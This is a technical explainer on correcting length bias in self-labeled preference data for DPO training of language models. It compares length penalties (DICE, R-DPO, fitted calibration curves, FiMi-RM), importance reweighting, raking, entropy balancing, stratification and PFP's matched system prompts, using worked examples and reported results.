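Chen and colleagues don't report how long Zephyr's answers were before this training, but the win rates give some indication. Across the six versions in the table, the ratio of the raw win rate to the length-controlled one rises steadily with answer length, from 0.63 at 876 characters to 1.20 at 2,600. Zephyr's original ratio was 0.84, between those of the versions averaging 1,185 and 1,848 characters. If the pattern holds for the original model too, training on pairs with almost no mean gap made its answers longer.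 Llama-3's ratio rose from 0.85 to 1.12 over two rounds of DICE, which suggests that its answers also got longer.

Chen and colleagues also trained Zephyr on labels it assigned when prompted to act as a judge. For these labels, no penalty in the search brought the mean gap closer to zero than $\alpha = 0$, so they applied none. One round of this training raised the ratio from 0.84 to 1.16, so the answers probably grew much longer here too.

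DPO itself may cause part of the growth in answer length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that the optimization is sensitive to the lengths of the two responses. A modified version of DPO that reduces this sensitivity shortened outputs by 10–40%. If DPO itself tends to lengthen answers, correcting the labels can remove only part of the growth.

Repeating the correction didn't keep DICE improving either. In a third round, the length-controlled win rate fell from 20.71% to 14.02% for Zephyr and from 27.55% to 20.61% for Llama-3. Models trained on the prompted judge's labels also got worse in the third round, but by less. Chen and colleagues suspect that using the same prompts in every round contributed to the decline.

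### The penalty as a regression slope

A simple model shows what the search for $\alpha$ actually estimates. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the raw score $s$ and length $\ell$ of the sampled responses follow a joint normal distribution. The shaped score is $u = s - \alpha\ell$. The labeler picks the best and worst of $K$ responses by $u$, and their expected difference in $u$ is $d_K\,\sigma_u$, where $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of $u$ and $d_K$ is the expected range of $K$ standard normal draws (3.53 for 16 responses). Multiplying this difference by the slope of length on $u$ gives the expected length gap:

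$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_w - \ell_l] = \frac{\text{Cov}(\ell, u)}{\sigma_u^2}\, d_K\, \sigma_u = d_K\,\frac{\text{Cov}(s,\ell) - \alpha\,\sigma_\ell^2}{\sigma_u}$$

The gap is zero when the numerator is zero, which happens at

$$\alpha^\star = \frac{\text{Cov}(s,\ell)}{\sigma_\ell^2}$$

This is the slope of an ordinary regression of score on length, and it doesn't depend on the number of responses. Subtracting $\alpha^\star \ell$ leaves the residual of that regression, which is the part of the score that length can't predict.

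But length can also predict part of the score because longer responses tend to contain more useful material. Suppose that the raw score is true quality plus a bias of $b$ points per character, and that quality itself rises by an average of $g$ points per character. The regression slope is then $g + b$. Only $b$ is bias, but the penalty removes both. The labeler then picks the response with the highest quality relative to the average for its length, which may not be the best response overall.

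For example, let $g$ be 0.010 and $b$ be 0.013, which add up to the 0.023 that DICE used. Suppose one response is 1,000 characters longer than another and truly better by 8 points. Its raw lead is 21 points, because bias adds 13. A penalty of 0.013 per character would leave it ahead by the correct 8 points. A penalty of 0.023 per character would put it 2 points behind, and the worse response would become the chosen one.

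Scores and lengths alone aren't enough to determine how much of the slope is bias, because every way of splitting 0.023 between $g$ and $b$ predicts the same data. Separating the two requires outside information about quality, such as trusted labels on the same responses. The ablation doesn't settle how much is bias either, because Chen and colleagues tried no penalty between zero and 0.023, and a value in that range might have done better.

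The raw scores contain useful information. On 500 pairs from Zephyr's first round, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's choice 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. GPT-4o's preference for longer answers may account for some of that agreement.

### What one number leaves free

A single penalty can set only one statistic. If the slope differs between prompts, $\alpha^\star$ is a weighted average of the slopes, and prompts whose responses vary most in length tend to get the most weight. Suppose the slope is 0.030 for requests for an explanation and 0.016 for factual questions, with equal weight on each. A penalty of 0.023 then leaves a net bonus of 0.007 points per character on explanations and a net penalty of 0.007 on factual questions. The mean gap is zero, but the labels still favor longer explanations and now favor shorter factual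 answers.

The search also doesn't control the shape of the gap's distribution. In the normal model, a zero mean gap implies that the longer response wins half the time, but real lengths are skewed. In Anthropic's data, chosen responses are only 3.9 tokens longer on average, yet the longer response wins 58% of the time in Zhao and colleagues' test set. Chen and colleagues report the mean gap and show a histogram but don't report how often the longer response won after shaping.

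The penalty also leaves every other feature of the responses unconstrained, and some gain influence. Suppose the labeler favors bullet points, and bullet points are unrelated to length. Removing the length trend reduces the variation in scores, so bullet points account for a larger share of what remains. If length explained 36% of the variance, which is within the range Park and colleagues measured, the standard deviation of the scores falls to 80% of what it was. The average difference in bullet points between chosen and rejected responses then grows by 25%. Differences in true quality that are unrelated to length grow by the same factor, which is one way the penalty can improve the labels.

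The effect of a length penalty is harder to predict for a feature that tends to accompany length. Long answers often contain more bullet points, so the penalty also tends to lower the scores of answers with many bullet points. This may weaken, cancel or reverse the labeler's preference for bullet points.

### A penalty in the training loss

An earlier method puts the penalty in DPO's loss and leaves the labels alone. Park and colleagues added a charge of $\lambda$ per token to the reinforcement learning objective from which DPO derives, then solved for the score as before. The result is a length-regularized version of DPO, called R-DPO:

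$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \lambda\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

The new term attributes part of the label to the length difference. If the chosen response is longer, the loss is already lower, so the model learns less from the pair. With $\lambda = 0.01$, which Park and colleagues used for dialogue, a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer adds 1 to the expression inside $\sigma$. At the start of training, when the two implicit rewards are equal, that pair gets a weight of 0.27 instead of the usual 0.50. A pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens shorter gets 0.73.

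The penalized models' answers were only slightly longer than those of the model before DPO. Park and colleagues compared the penalized models with unpenalized ones whose answers were equally short because a larger $\beta$ had kept those models close to the reference model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the penalized models' win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

The penalty also changed how training progressed. On dialogue, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers within the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate peaked at that point. The penalized model kept improving for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO learns the easy length signal first and then fails to learn subtler aspects of quality.

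But the penalty didn't remove the length trend from the implicit reward. With a strong penalty, the implicit reward was negatively correlated with length on the training pairs, which looks like an overcorrection. Yet among the answers the same models then wrote, longer ones still scored higher. A developer who used such a model to label its own responses would still need to correct for length.

Chen and colleagues compared R-DPO with DICE on Zephyr's self-labeled pairs. R-DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 16.30% with $\lambda = 0.02$ and 16.03% with $\lambda = 0.05$, against 18.88% for DICE. The stronger R-DPO penalty produced answers of 2,030 characters, close to DICE's 2,109, so length doesn't explain the difference. More likely, R-DPO did worse because it had to learn from the pairs that the biased scores had selected, whereas DICE selected new ones. The test covered only two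 values of $\lambda$ and one model, though.

### Penalties that follow a curve

Both DICE and R-DPO charge the same amount for every additional unit of length. If the bias is strong among short responses and weak among long ones, a constant charge is too small for the former and too large for the latter. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, replaced the straight line with a curve estimated from the scores. They treat a score as the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length:

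$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

To estimate the bias at a given length, they use locally weighted regression. The method takes the scored responses of similar length, gives the nearest ones the most weight, fits a straight line through them and reads off its value at that length. Repeating this for every length traces a curve, $\hat r(|y|)$, and a few more passes reduce the influence of outliers. The corrected difference between two responses is

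$$\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \big[\hat r(|y_1|) - \hat r(|y_2|)\big]$$

This takes no training and no trusted data, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. But it works only if the curve measures bias alone. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the expected difference in true quality between two responses is zero, whatever their lengths. DICE's target relies on much the same assumption, though the DICE paper doesn't state it. In the earlier example, this means $g$ must be zero.

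The curve also pools responses to different prompts. If some prompts get both long answers and high scores, the curve will include differences between prompts that are unrelated to how the reward model ranks two answers to the same prompt. DICE avoids this because it measures the gap only within pairs.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model has to identify the better of two responses. Across 33 reward models, the average score rose by 3.11 points with the curve and by 2.18 with a constant penalty of 0.001 per character. The average strength of the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02 with the curve, but only to 0.21 with the constant penalty. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the constant penalty, because reward models use different scales and no single penalty can suit them all. DICE's search would have chosen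 a separate penalty for each model.

They then used the corrected scores to label a model's own responses for DPO. The results below are with a reward model called FsfairX as the labeler.

| Labels used for DPO | Llama-3-8B: length-controlled win rate | Llama-3-8B: characters | Gemma-2-9B: length-controlled win rate | Gemma-2-9B: characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 23.91% | 1,967 | 46.96% | 1,521 |
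| Uncorrected scores | 41.82% | 2,404 | 62.79% | 2,365 |
| Constant penalty | 49.98% | 1,989 | 67.46% | 1,491 |
| Fitted curve | 51.37% | 1,867 | 69.54% | 1,798 |

These figures include the answer lengths before training, which are missing for Zephyr. With the fitted curve removing the length trend from the scores, Llama's answers became 5% shorter but Gemma's became 18% longer. A second reward model gave nearly the same result. The constant penalty kept Gemma's answers at about their original length but gave the model a lower length-controlled win rate.

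Even with the correction, training lowered Gemma's average score on eight standard benchmarks. The score fell from 63.69 to 60.79 with the fitted curve and to 58.88 with uncorrected labels.

Huang and colleagues add a constant that sets how much of the curve to subtract, for cases where longer answers are better. A developer could set this constant so that the longer response wins as often as it does in comparable pairs from a trusted dataset. The correction would then have a trusted target instead of zero, but the same constant would still apply to every type of prompt.

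Zhao and colleagues also fit a curve, but they use it to retrain the reward model. Their method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model and lets it acquire a length bias. A small second network then learns to predict the reward model's scores from response length alone. In the last stage, the reward model trains on human-labeled pairs with an extra term in its loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \big|\rho(r, \hat r)\big|$$

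Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, $\hat r$ is the second network's prediction and $\rho$ is the correlation between the predictions and the actual scores. The second term pushes the reward model to give scores that can't be predicted from length. Because the length curve changes as the reward model does, training alternates between the two networks, eight steps at a time.

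The curve in their experiment leveled off at about 100 tokens. Among responses longer than that, a constant penalty per token keeps growing with length although the bias has nearly stopped growing, so it unjustifiably favors the shorter response.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the base, the uncorrected reward model was right on 80.7% of pairs where people chose the longer response and 56.9% of pairs where they chose the shorter one. FiMi-RM was right on 73.6% and 65.7%, while overall accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.8%. Zhao and colleagues then used each reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs for DPO. The policy trained on FiMi-RM's labels had a length-controlled win rate of 62.2% against the model before DPO, compared with 58.6% for the uncorrected labels and 57.7% for a constant penalty. Its answers averaged 174 tokens, compared with 254 for the uncorrected labels and 227 for the constant penalty.

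Unlike DICE's search and Huang and colleagues' curve, FiMi-RM keeps human labels in the loss, so removing length information that predicts people's choices makes the Bradley-Terry term worse. This safeguard is only partial, because the labels may share the bias and the second term still pulls the correlation toward zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that zero may be the wrong target, since people often value detail and sometimes ask for it.

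*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* handles explicit length requests through training instead of a penalty. The method adds preference examples that teach a reward model to distinguish people's content preferences from whether a response meets a stated length requirement. A DPO version applies the idea directly to the language model.

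## Can reweighting or stratifying the pairs produce the match?

Reweighting or stratifying the pairs can reproduce a trusted dataset's length statistics if the self-labeled data include enough pairs of every kind found in the trusted data. Reweighting changes how much each pair counts in training but keeps the labels, unlike a length penalty, which changes which response wins a pair. Stratification sorts the pairs into groups and then balances each group. Both methods reduce the amount of usable data, and the loss grows quickly with the size of the bias.

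### The weight of a pair

To match the frequency of a feature $f$, a developer gives each self-labeled pair with that feature the weight

$$w(f) = \frac{p_{\text{trusted}}(f)}{p_{\text{self}}(f)}$$

where the two terms are the feature's frequencies in the trusted and self-labeled data. Statisticians call this an importance weight. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, it is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for each "longer wins" pair and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for each "shorter wins" pair. In DPO, the weight simply multiplies the pair's loss.

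Reweighting by one feature gives pairs of the same kind the same weight, whether their labels are right or wrong. A developer who knew which labels were wrong would give a weight of 1 to the 600 correct "longer wins" pairs and 0 to the 200 wrong ones. Those ideal weights average 0.75, the same as the weight calculated from the frequencies. Because reweighting applies that average to correct and wrong pairs alike, 15% of the weight in the example stayed on wrong labels.

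The weights can also change the mix of prompts. Suppose half of the 1,000 prompts ask for explanations, where the labeler picked the longer response 90% of the time, and half are factual questions, where it did so 70% of the time. Most of the "shorter wins" pairs are factual questions, and doubling their weight raises the factual share of the training data from 50% to 56%. Calculating the weights separately for each type of prompt avoids this. It also lets each type have its own target, which a single length penalty can't do.

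### How much data is left

Unequal weights make training noisier because fewer pairs do most of the work. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For the example, this gives $1{,}000^2 / (800 \times 0.75^2 + 200 \times 2^2) = 800$, so an average over the 1,000 weighted pairs is about as noisy as an average over 800 equally weighted ones. Dropping 500 "longer wins" pairs at random would produce the same match but leave only 500 pairs, so reweighting makes better use of the data.

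The effective size falls quickly as the datasets diverge. The table keeps the trusted rate at 60% and varies the labeler's rate.

| Longer response wins in self-labeled data | Weight of a "longer wins" pair | Weight of a "shorter wins" pair | Effective size of 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.00 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 2 | 800 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 4 | 500 |
| 95% | 0.63 | 8 | 279 |
| 99% | 0.61 | 40 | 61 |

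In the last row, ten pairs carry 40% of the total weight. If two of them have wrong labels, those two mistakes make up 8% of the training signal.

Matching the whole distribution of the length gap can leave an even smaller effective share of the data. If the gaps in both datasets are normally distributed with the same spread and means $\delta$ standard deviations apart, that share is $e^{-\delta^2}$, or 78% for half a standard deviation, 37% for one and less than 2% for two.

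Reweighting cannot help if the labeler never picks the shorter response, because there are no pairs with a shorter winner to count more heavily. This is a failure of overlap, the condition that every kind of pair that needs weight occurs in both datasets. Self-labeled data are prone to it because one model writes both responses. If that model never hedges, for example, the data contain no pairs in which a hedged answer wins. A kind of pair that only the self-labeled data contain is a less serious problem, because the developer can give those pairs a weight of zero and still match the rest.

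### Matching several features at once

Calculating a separate weight for each combination of features can leave too few pairs in each cell of the table when there are several features. Ten bins for length, three levels each for bullet points and hedging, and ten types of prompt already make 900 cells. With 5,000 pairs, the average cell would contain fewer than six, and many would be empty.

Raking, a method that Deming and Stephan published in 1940, needs only the overall frequency of each feature. It adjusts the weights to match the first feature, then the second, and so on. Each step slightly disturbs the earlier matches, so the procedure cycles through the features until the weights settle.

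Suppose the labeler prefers both longer responses and responses with more bullet points. In the trusted data, the longer response wins 60% of the time and the response with more bullet points wins 50% of the time. Raking the 1,000 pairs to those two targets gives the following result.

| Chosen response | Self-labeled pairs | Weight of each pair | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, more bullet points | 600 | 0.61 | 364 |
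| Longer, fewer bullet points | 200 | 1.18 | 236 |
| Shorter, more bullet points | 100 | 1.36 | 136 |
| Shorter, fewer bullet points | 100 | 2.64 | 264 |

Both targets now match, and the effective size is 724. But raking preserves the association between the two features in the self-labeled data. If length and bullet points are unrelated in the trusted data, responses with both should win 30% of the time, but after raking they win 36% of the time by weight. A developer can add the combination as a third target, though this makes the weights more uneven.

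Entropy balancing extends the same idea to averages and other statistics that don't require bins. Hainmueller (2012), in *Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects*, designed it for studies of treatment effects, where it reweights the untreated group until its measured characteristics match those of the treated group. Hainmueller and Xu (2013), in *ebalance*, also describe using it to reweight a survey sample to the known characteristics of a population, which is closer to matching a trusted dataset.

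The method looks for the weights that hit every target while staying as close as possible to equal. In symbols, it solves

$$\min_{w} \sum_i w_i \log\frac{w_i}{q_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i\, c_r(x_i) = m_r \ \text{ for } r = 1,\dots,R, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1, \quad w_i > 0$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th self-labeled pair, $q_i$ is its starting weight (normally $1/n$ for $n$ pairs), $c_r$ is a statistic such as the length gap, and $m_r$ is the average of that statistic in the trusted data. The solution has a simple form:

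$$w_i = \frac{q_i \exp\!\big(-\sum_r \lambda_r c_r(x_i)\big)}{\sum_j q_j \exp\!\big(-\sum_r \lambda_r c_r(x_j)\big)}$$

Each target adds one unknown number, $\lambda_r$, regardless of the number of pairs. The problem also has a single best solution, which Hainmueller's algorithm usually finds within seconds. Entropy balancing would give the same weights as the table if its targets were the two frequencies from the raking example.

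But it matches only the statistics on the developer's list. If the only target is a mean length gap of zero, it would leave the earlier ten-pair example unchanged, and the longer response would still win nine times out of ten. Hainmueller recommends matching at least the mean of every relevant feature and allows for variances and interactions too. For length, a developer should also match how often the longer response wins.

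Poor overlap also affects entropy balancing. If the trusted mean gap is negative and every self-labeled gap is positive, no set of positive weights can reach the target. Hainmueller gives the example of a treated group that is 1% men and an untreated group that is 99% men. If the untreated group had 1,000 people, its ten women would have to receive 99% of the weight.

Hainmueller suggests trimming very large weights to reduce the noise, but this can undo the match. If a developer caps the weight of 40 in the earlier table at 5, the "longer wins" pairs end up with 92% of the total weight instead of 60%.

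### Sorting the pairs into bins

The length balancing described earlier is a form of stratification that makes the longer response win half the time in every bin. To match a trusted dataset, the developer instead drops or reweights pairs until the longer response wins as often in each bin as it does in the same bin of the trusted data.

Coarse bins leave some of the bias. Suppose a bin covers length gaps of up to 200 tokens and the developer balances it so that the longer response wins half the time. If the gap averages 120 tokens when the longer response wins and 80 when the shorter one does, the chosen responses are still 20 tokens longer on average. Bins of 10 tokens nearly eliminate this difference, but they need far more trusted data. If 500 trusted pairs fill 50 such bins evenly, each bin has only ten pairs, and a 60% rate estimated from ten pairs has a standard error of about 15 points.

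But a few bins are often enough. The statistician William Cochran calculated in 1968 how much of the bias from one feature disappears when researchers compare groups within bins. If the feature is normally distributed and has a straight-line effect, two equal-sized bins remove 64% of the bias, three remove 79% and five remove 90%. By the same calculation, ten remove 96%.

Later researchers found a similar figure for bins based on a propensity score, which combines many features into one number. For preference data, the score would be the estimated probability that a pair comes from the trusted dataset. *The performance of different propensity score methods for estimating marginal hazard ratios* reports that five bins remove about 90% of the bias when effects are linear. *Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences* notes that large datasets may need more than five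 bins, and describes a study of schools that dropped its lowest bin because that bin had no matches.

The 90% figure may not apply to length bias, which isn't linear. Zhao and colleagues found that the bias levels off at greater lengths, so short responses probably need narrower bins than long ones. *Generalized coarsened confounding for causal effects* cites simulations in which bins of equal size didn't always produce stable estimates. For bias that remains within bins, *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* recommends a regression adjustment inside each one. The equivalent for preference data would be a small length penalty fitted separately in each bin.

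### Comparing answers of similar length

Stratification can also correct a benchmark. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval with five reference answers to each question instead of one. GPT-4 wrote the five answers, each to fit a different 200-word range, from 0–200 up to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference in the same range.

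Hu and colleagues used it to check how much of DPO's apparent benefit comes from longer answers. They tested three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model, before and after DPO.

| Model size | Average words before and after DPO | Gain in win rate on AlpacaEval | Gain in win rate on AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 4.73 points | 3.20 points |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 6.47 points | 5.10 points |
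| 70B | 184 → 267 | 8.33 points | 6.96 points |

The gains shrank by 16% to 32%, so most of the improvement remained when answers of similar length were compared. But the bins are too wide to remove all of the length effect. An answer that grows from 204 to 283 words stays in the same bin and may still benefit from the added length. These models' answers probably fall mostly in the lowest two bins, so the correction may be closer to Cochran's figure for two bins than to his figure for five.

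Hu and colleagues also collected human judgments of three sets of GPT-4 answers produced with different prompts. On AdapAlpaca, the GPT-4 judge's win rates were within about one point of the human ones. On the original benchmark, the length-controlled win rates differed from the human ones by 7 to 24 points. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence against the length-controlled rate, but the comparison is unfair because that rate estimates what would happen at equal length, whereas the human judges saw answers of unequal length. Length affected their judgments too, since the concise answers won 10.8% of human comparisons against the original references and 29.6% against references of similar length.

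### Balanced sampling and length filters

The simplest way to stratify preference data is to separate the pairs in which the longer response won from the rest. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, used this split in a method for choosing training pairs. Each pair in their data has a label for one aspect of quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. They train a small reward model for each aspect and keep the pairs on which the scores agree most, so a length bias in these models would distort the selection.

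To limit that bias, they change how often each group appears in the reward models' training data. If $f^+$ is the share of pairs in which the chosen response is at least as long as the rejected one, and $f^-$ is the rest, the new share is

$$\hat f^+ = \frac{e^{f^+/\tau}}{e^{f^+/\tau} + e^{f^-/\tau}}$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how strongly the sampling evens out the groups. If $f^+$ is 80%, a $\tau$ of 1 lowers it to 65%, and very large values bring it close to 50%. Values below about 0.43 make the imbalance worse. Zhang and colleagues don't use a trusted rate to set $\tau$, but a developer could. A $\tau$ of about 1.48 would give the 60% in the running example.

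They combine the sampling with a penalty of $\rho$ per unit of length, which they subtract both in the training loss and when they score pairs. As written, the two subtractions can cancel. A reward model that fits the data perfectly would make up for the first by favoring length more, and the second would only undo that. Any benefit must therefore come from incomplete fitting, which is plausible because the reward models train for one epoch.

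With Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty raised the raw win rate from 11.70% to 13.81% at $\rho = 0.001$, but only to 11.85% at $\rho = 0.1$. Without the penalty or balanced sampling, the method mostly selected pairs in which the chosen response was much longer. Zhang and colleagues did not remove balanced sampling on its own, so its separate effect is unclear.

Their results also suggest that losing data isn't always harmful. With both corrections, the 30% of pairs the method selected gave Llama-3.1-8B a length-controlled win rate of 26.11%, compared with 21.14% for all the pairs. But this selection removed conflicting labels, whereas weights based on length alone remove good and bad labels alike.

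A blunter approach is to discard every pair with a large length gap. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, describes such a filter. In some of the pairs, a large model wrote the chosen response and a much smaller one wrote the rejected response. In others, GPT-4.1 judged responses from several models. In both kinds, the chosen response tended to be longer. The gap exceeded 564 tokens in a fifth of the first kind and 538 tokens in a fifth of the second. For ordinary chat and multi-turn conversations, the developers kept only pairs with a gap of at most 100 tokens. They chose this cutoff by training models with several cutoffs and comparing performance, answer length and their own impressions of the answers.

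The filter made the model's answers much shorter. Scores on mathematics benchmarks such as AIME and MATH fell after DPO, but the developers almost always preferred the shorter answers in informal tests. The filtered model was also better after the next stage, reinforcement learning. The developers suspect this is because concise answers made better use of that stage's limited tokens.

This filter doesn't match a trusted dataset. It limits the size of the length gap but not its direction, so all the pairs would pass even if the chosen response were 90 tokens longer in every one. The filter may also discard useful pairs. *Olmo 3* reports that a large difference in quality between the two responses is critical for DPO, and the large model's best answers may also be its longest. Restricting the filter to chat data limits this risk.

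### Synthetic data as reweighted real data

An older analysis uses importance weights in the opposite direction. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, asked what weights a developer implicitly applies by training on uncorrected synthetic pairs. Their answer is that such training is equivalent to training on real, human-labeled pairs with the weights

$$v(x, y_1, y_2, \ell) = \frac{P_{\text{synthetic}}(x, y_1, y_2, \ell)}{P_{\text{real}}(x, y_1, y_2, \ell)}$$

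If $v$ is 1 everywhere, the synthetic data introduce no distortion, but wrong labels can make $v$ very large. Suppose that a labeling model flips 10% of labels at random, and that people would choose a certain response only 1% of the time. When the labeling model chooses that response, the implicit weight $v$ is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.99/0.01 = 10.8$, so a few clear mistakes have the same effect as counting rare human choices about eleven times. Weighting each pair by $1/v$ would be the ideal correction, but it requires an estimate of $v$ for every pair instead of one frequency per feature.

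RMBoost is meant to keep $v$ near 1 by having a model write one response and then a deliberately better or worse version of it. Its median $v$ was closer to 1 than that of RLCD, an earlier method that uses two contrasting prompts to produce a good and a bad response. On a set of long answers to questions, both methods tended to make the preferred response longer, but RMBoost's chosen-to-rejected length ratios were closer to those in the human-labeled data. Adding RMBoost's pairs to the human-labeled ones raised a small reward model's accuracy from 63.67% to 67.97%, while RLCD's pairs raised it to 64.06%.

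Shen and colleagues say the closer length ratios partly explain this result, but they didn't vary length separately. Their calculation also leaves out label errors for RMBoost. They cancel the label probabilities because swapping the order of the responses makes both labels equally common overall. But this doesn't make them equally likely for a given pair, so the calculation wouldn't detect a supposedly worse response that is actually better.

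### Choosing between weights and a penalty

Reweighting keeps every label but reduces the effective amount of data. A penalty avoids that loss by changing labels instead. Which is better depends largely on how strong the bias is.

In the normal model used earlier for DICE, the labeler pairs the best and worst of 16 responses. Reweighting these pairs to a mean length gap of zero leaves an effective sample size of about 77% of the original if the correlation between score and length is 0.2, but only about 5% if it is 0.6. A length penalty avoids this loss because it re-ranks the same 16 responses and still produces a full pair for every prompt.

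But a penalty can turn a correct label into a wrong one, as it did in the earlier example of a longer response that was truly better by 8 points. Reweighting never creates a wrong label, although it can give existing wrong labels more influence. It is therefore safer when the bias is mild and most labels are correct.

The two methods also work together. If a penalty lowers the longer response's win rate from 80% to 65%, reweighting to the trusted rate of 60% loses only about 1% of the effective data, compared with 20% without the penalty.

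## Can the pairs be generated so that they match from the start?

Penalties and weights both work on responses the model has already written, so neither can supply a brief answer to a kind of prompt that the model never answers briefly. A developer can instead control what the model writes. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave the model an instruction for each prompt about the kind of answer to write, and chose the instructions so that their overall mix followed a trusted dataset. The model's answers stayed much shorter than with ordinary self-labeling, but probably not because of the matching itself.

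### How Preference Feature Preservation works

Preference Feature Preservation (PFP) describes a preference along five dimensions: style, tone, harmlessness, informativeness and the user's background knowledge. Each dimension has five sub-features. The sub-features of style are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency. Those of informativeness are relevance, practicality, depth, creativity and efficiency.

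Kim and colleagues took 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback as their trusted dataset. They gave GPT-4o each prompt with its chosen and rejected responses, and used it to label the sub-feature in each dimension that best explained the choice. The trusted distribution is the share of pairs labeled with each sub-feature. In the informativeness dimension, for example, about 65% of the pairs were labeled with depth.

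New prompts come without labeled responses, so PFP trains five small classifiers, one per dimension, to predict the sub-feature from the prompt alone. On held-out prompts, they were right only 50–54% of the time in four dimensions and 69% in informativeness, where always answering "depth" would have scored about 65%. They also overpredict common sub-features such as depth, which made up 82% of the informativeness predictions on new prompts.

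PFP therefore adjusts the predictions until their average equals the trusted distribution. Let $q(x)$ be the classifier's five probabilities for prompt $x$, $\tilde q(x)$ the adjusted ones, $P$ the trusted shares and $N$ the number of new prompts. For each dimension, PFP solves

$$\min_{\tilde q}\ \text{CE}(q, \tilde q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \tilde q(x) = P, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{5} \tilde q(x)_j = 1, \quad 0 \le \tilde q(x)_j \le 1$$

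CE is the cross-entropy, which grows as the adjusted probabilities move away from the original ones. Kim and colleagues solve the problem with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which is raking with two kinds of target: the trusted share for each sub-feature and a total of 1 for each prompt's probabilities.

Suppose there are four prompts and two options, depth and everything else. The classifier's average for depth is 82%, and the trusted share is 65%.

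| Prompt | Depth, according to the classifier | Depth, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how vaccines work | 95% | 87% |
| Compare two pension plans | 90% | 76% |
| Suggest a quick dinner | 80% | 59% |
| Convert five miles to kilometers | 63% | 38% |
| Average | 82% | 65% |

With two options, the algorithm multiplies every prompt's odds of depth by the same number, here about 0.36. The prompts keep their order, and the probabilities change most for those the classifier was least certain about.

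PFP then draws one sub-feature for each of the five dimensions from the adjusted probabilities, and GPT-4o turns these sub-features into a system prompt, a short instruction placed before the user's prompt. The system prompt might tell the model to act as a formal and precise expert, assume that the user knows only the basics, and answer in depth.

GPT-4o writes two system prompts from the same five sub-features, and the model writes one response to each. With a single system prompt, the two responses were too similar for the labels to be useful. The response with the higher implicit reward, computed using one of the two system prompts chosen at random, is labeled as the better one. The model then trains on the pair with DPO and starts another round on new prompts. With each round, GPT-4o's two system prompts become more alike, which makes the two responses harder to tell apart.

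### Results after four rounds

Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for four rounds of 5,000 prompts each. They compared PFP with SPA, the self-labeling method that PFP builds on, and with iterative DPO, in which a separate reward model labels the responses. The MT-Bench benchmark uses GPT-4 to grade answers from 0 to 10.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer (characters) | MT-Bench |
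|---|---|---|---|
| Before any preference training | 7.58% | 901 | 6.34 |
| DPO on the trusted pairs | 9.93% | 1,409 | 6.34 |
| The same, with system prompts | 9.27% | 1,135 | 6.61 |
| SPA | 14.23% | 2,412 | 6.56 |
| Iterative DPO | 13.13% | 1,709 | 6.53 |
| PFP | 15.24% | 1,187 | 6.88 |

The methods differ most clearly in answer length. Over the four rounds, average length grew by 71% with SPA, 21% with iterative DPO and 5% with PFP, compared with the DPO model each started from.

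The advantage in win rate is smaller and less certain. The table shows the best of three runs for each method, and the averages were 14.61% for PFP and 13.15% for SPA. With prompts from another dataset, PFP led only slightly after two rounds (12.51% to 12.17%) and scored slightly lower than SPA on MT-Bench.

Kim and colleagues also measured how far each model's answers drifted from those of the initial DPO model. They used GPT-4o to identify the most prominent sub-features in each model's AlpacaEval answers, then calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each model's distribution of sub-features and the initial model's. The distribution moved increasingly far from the initial model's under SPA and iterative DPO but changed little under PFP. However, this measures change rather than agreement with the trusted dataset, so a model that learned nothing after the initial DPO training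 would have zero divergence, the best possible score.

Another test used Anthropic's HHH benchmark, which contains pairs of answers that people have compared for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Over the four rounds, the share of pairs on which PFP matched people's choices rose from 47% to 73% for harmlessness and from 63% to 81% for honesty, while SPA and iterative DPO got noticeably worse on both. Averaged over the benchmark, PFP matched people's choices on 73.7% of pairs and SPA on 43.7%, which is below chance.

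These scores measure how the implicit reward ranks answers by other writers, so they don't show that PFP's own answers were safer or more honest. They still matter for self-labeling because the implicit reward also labels the next round's pairs.

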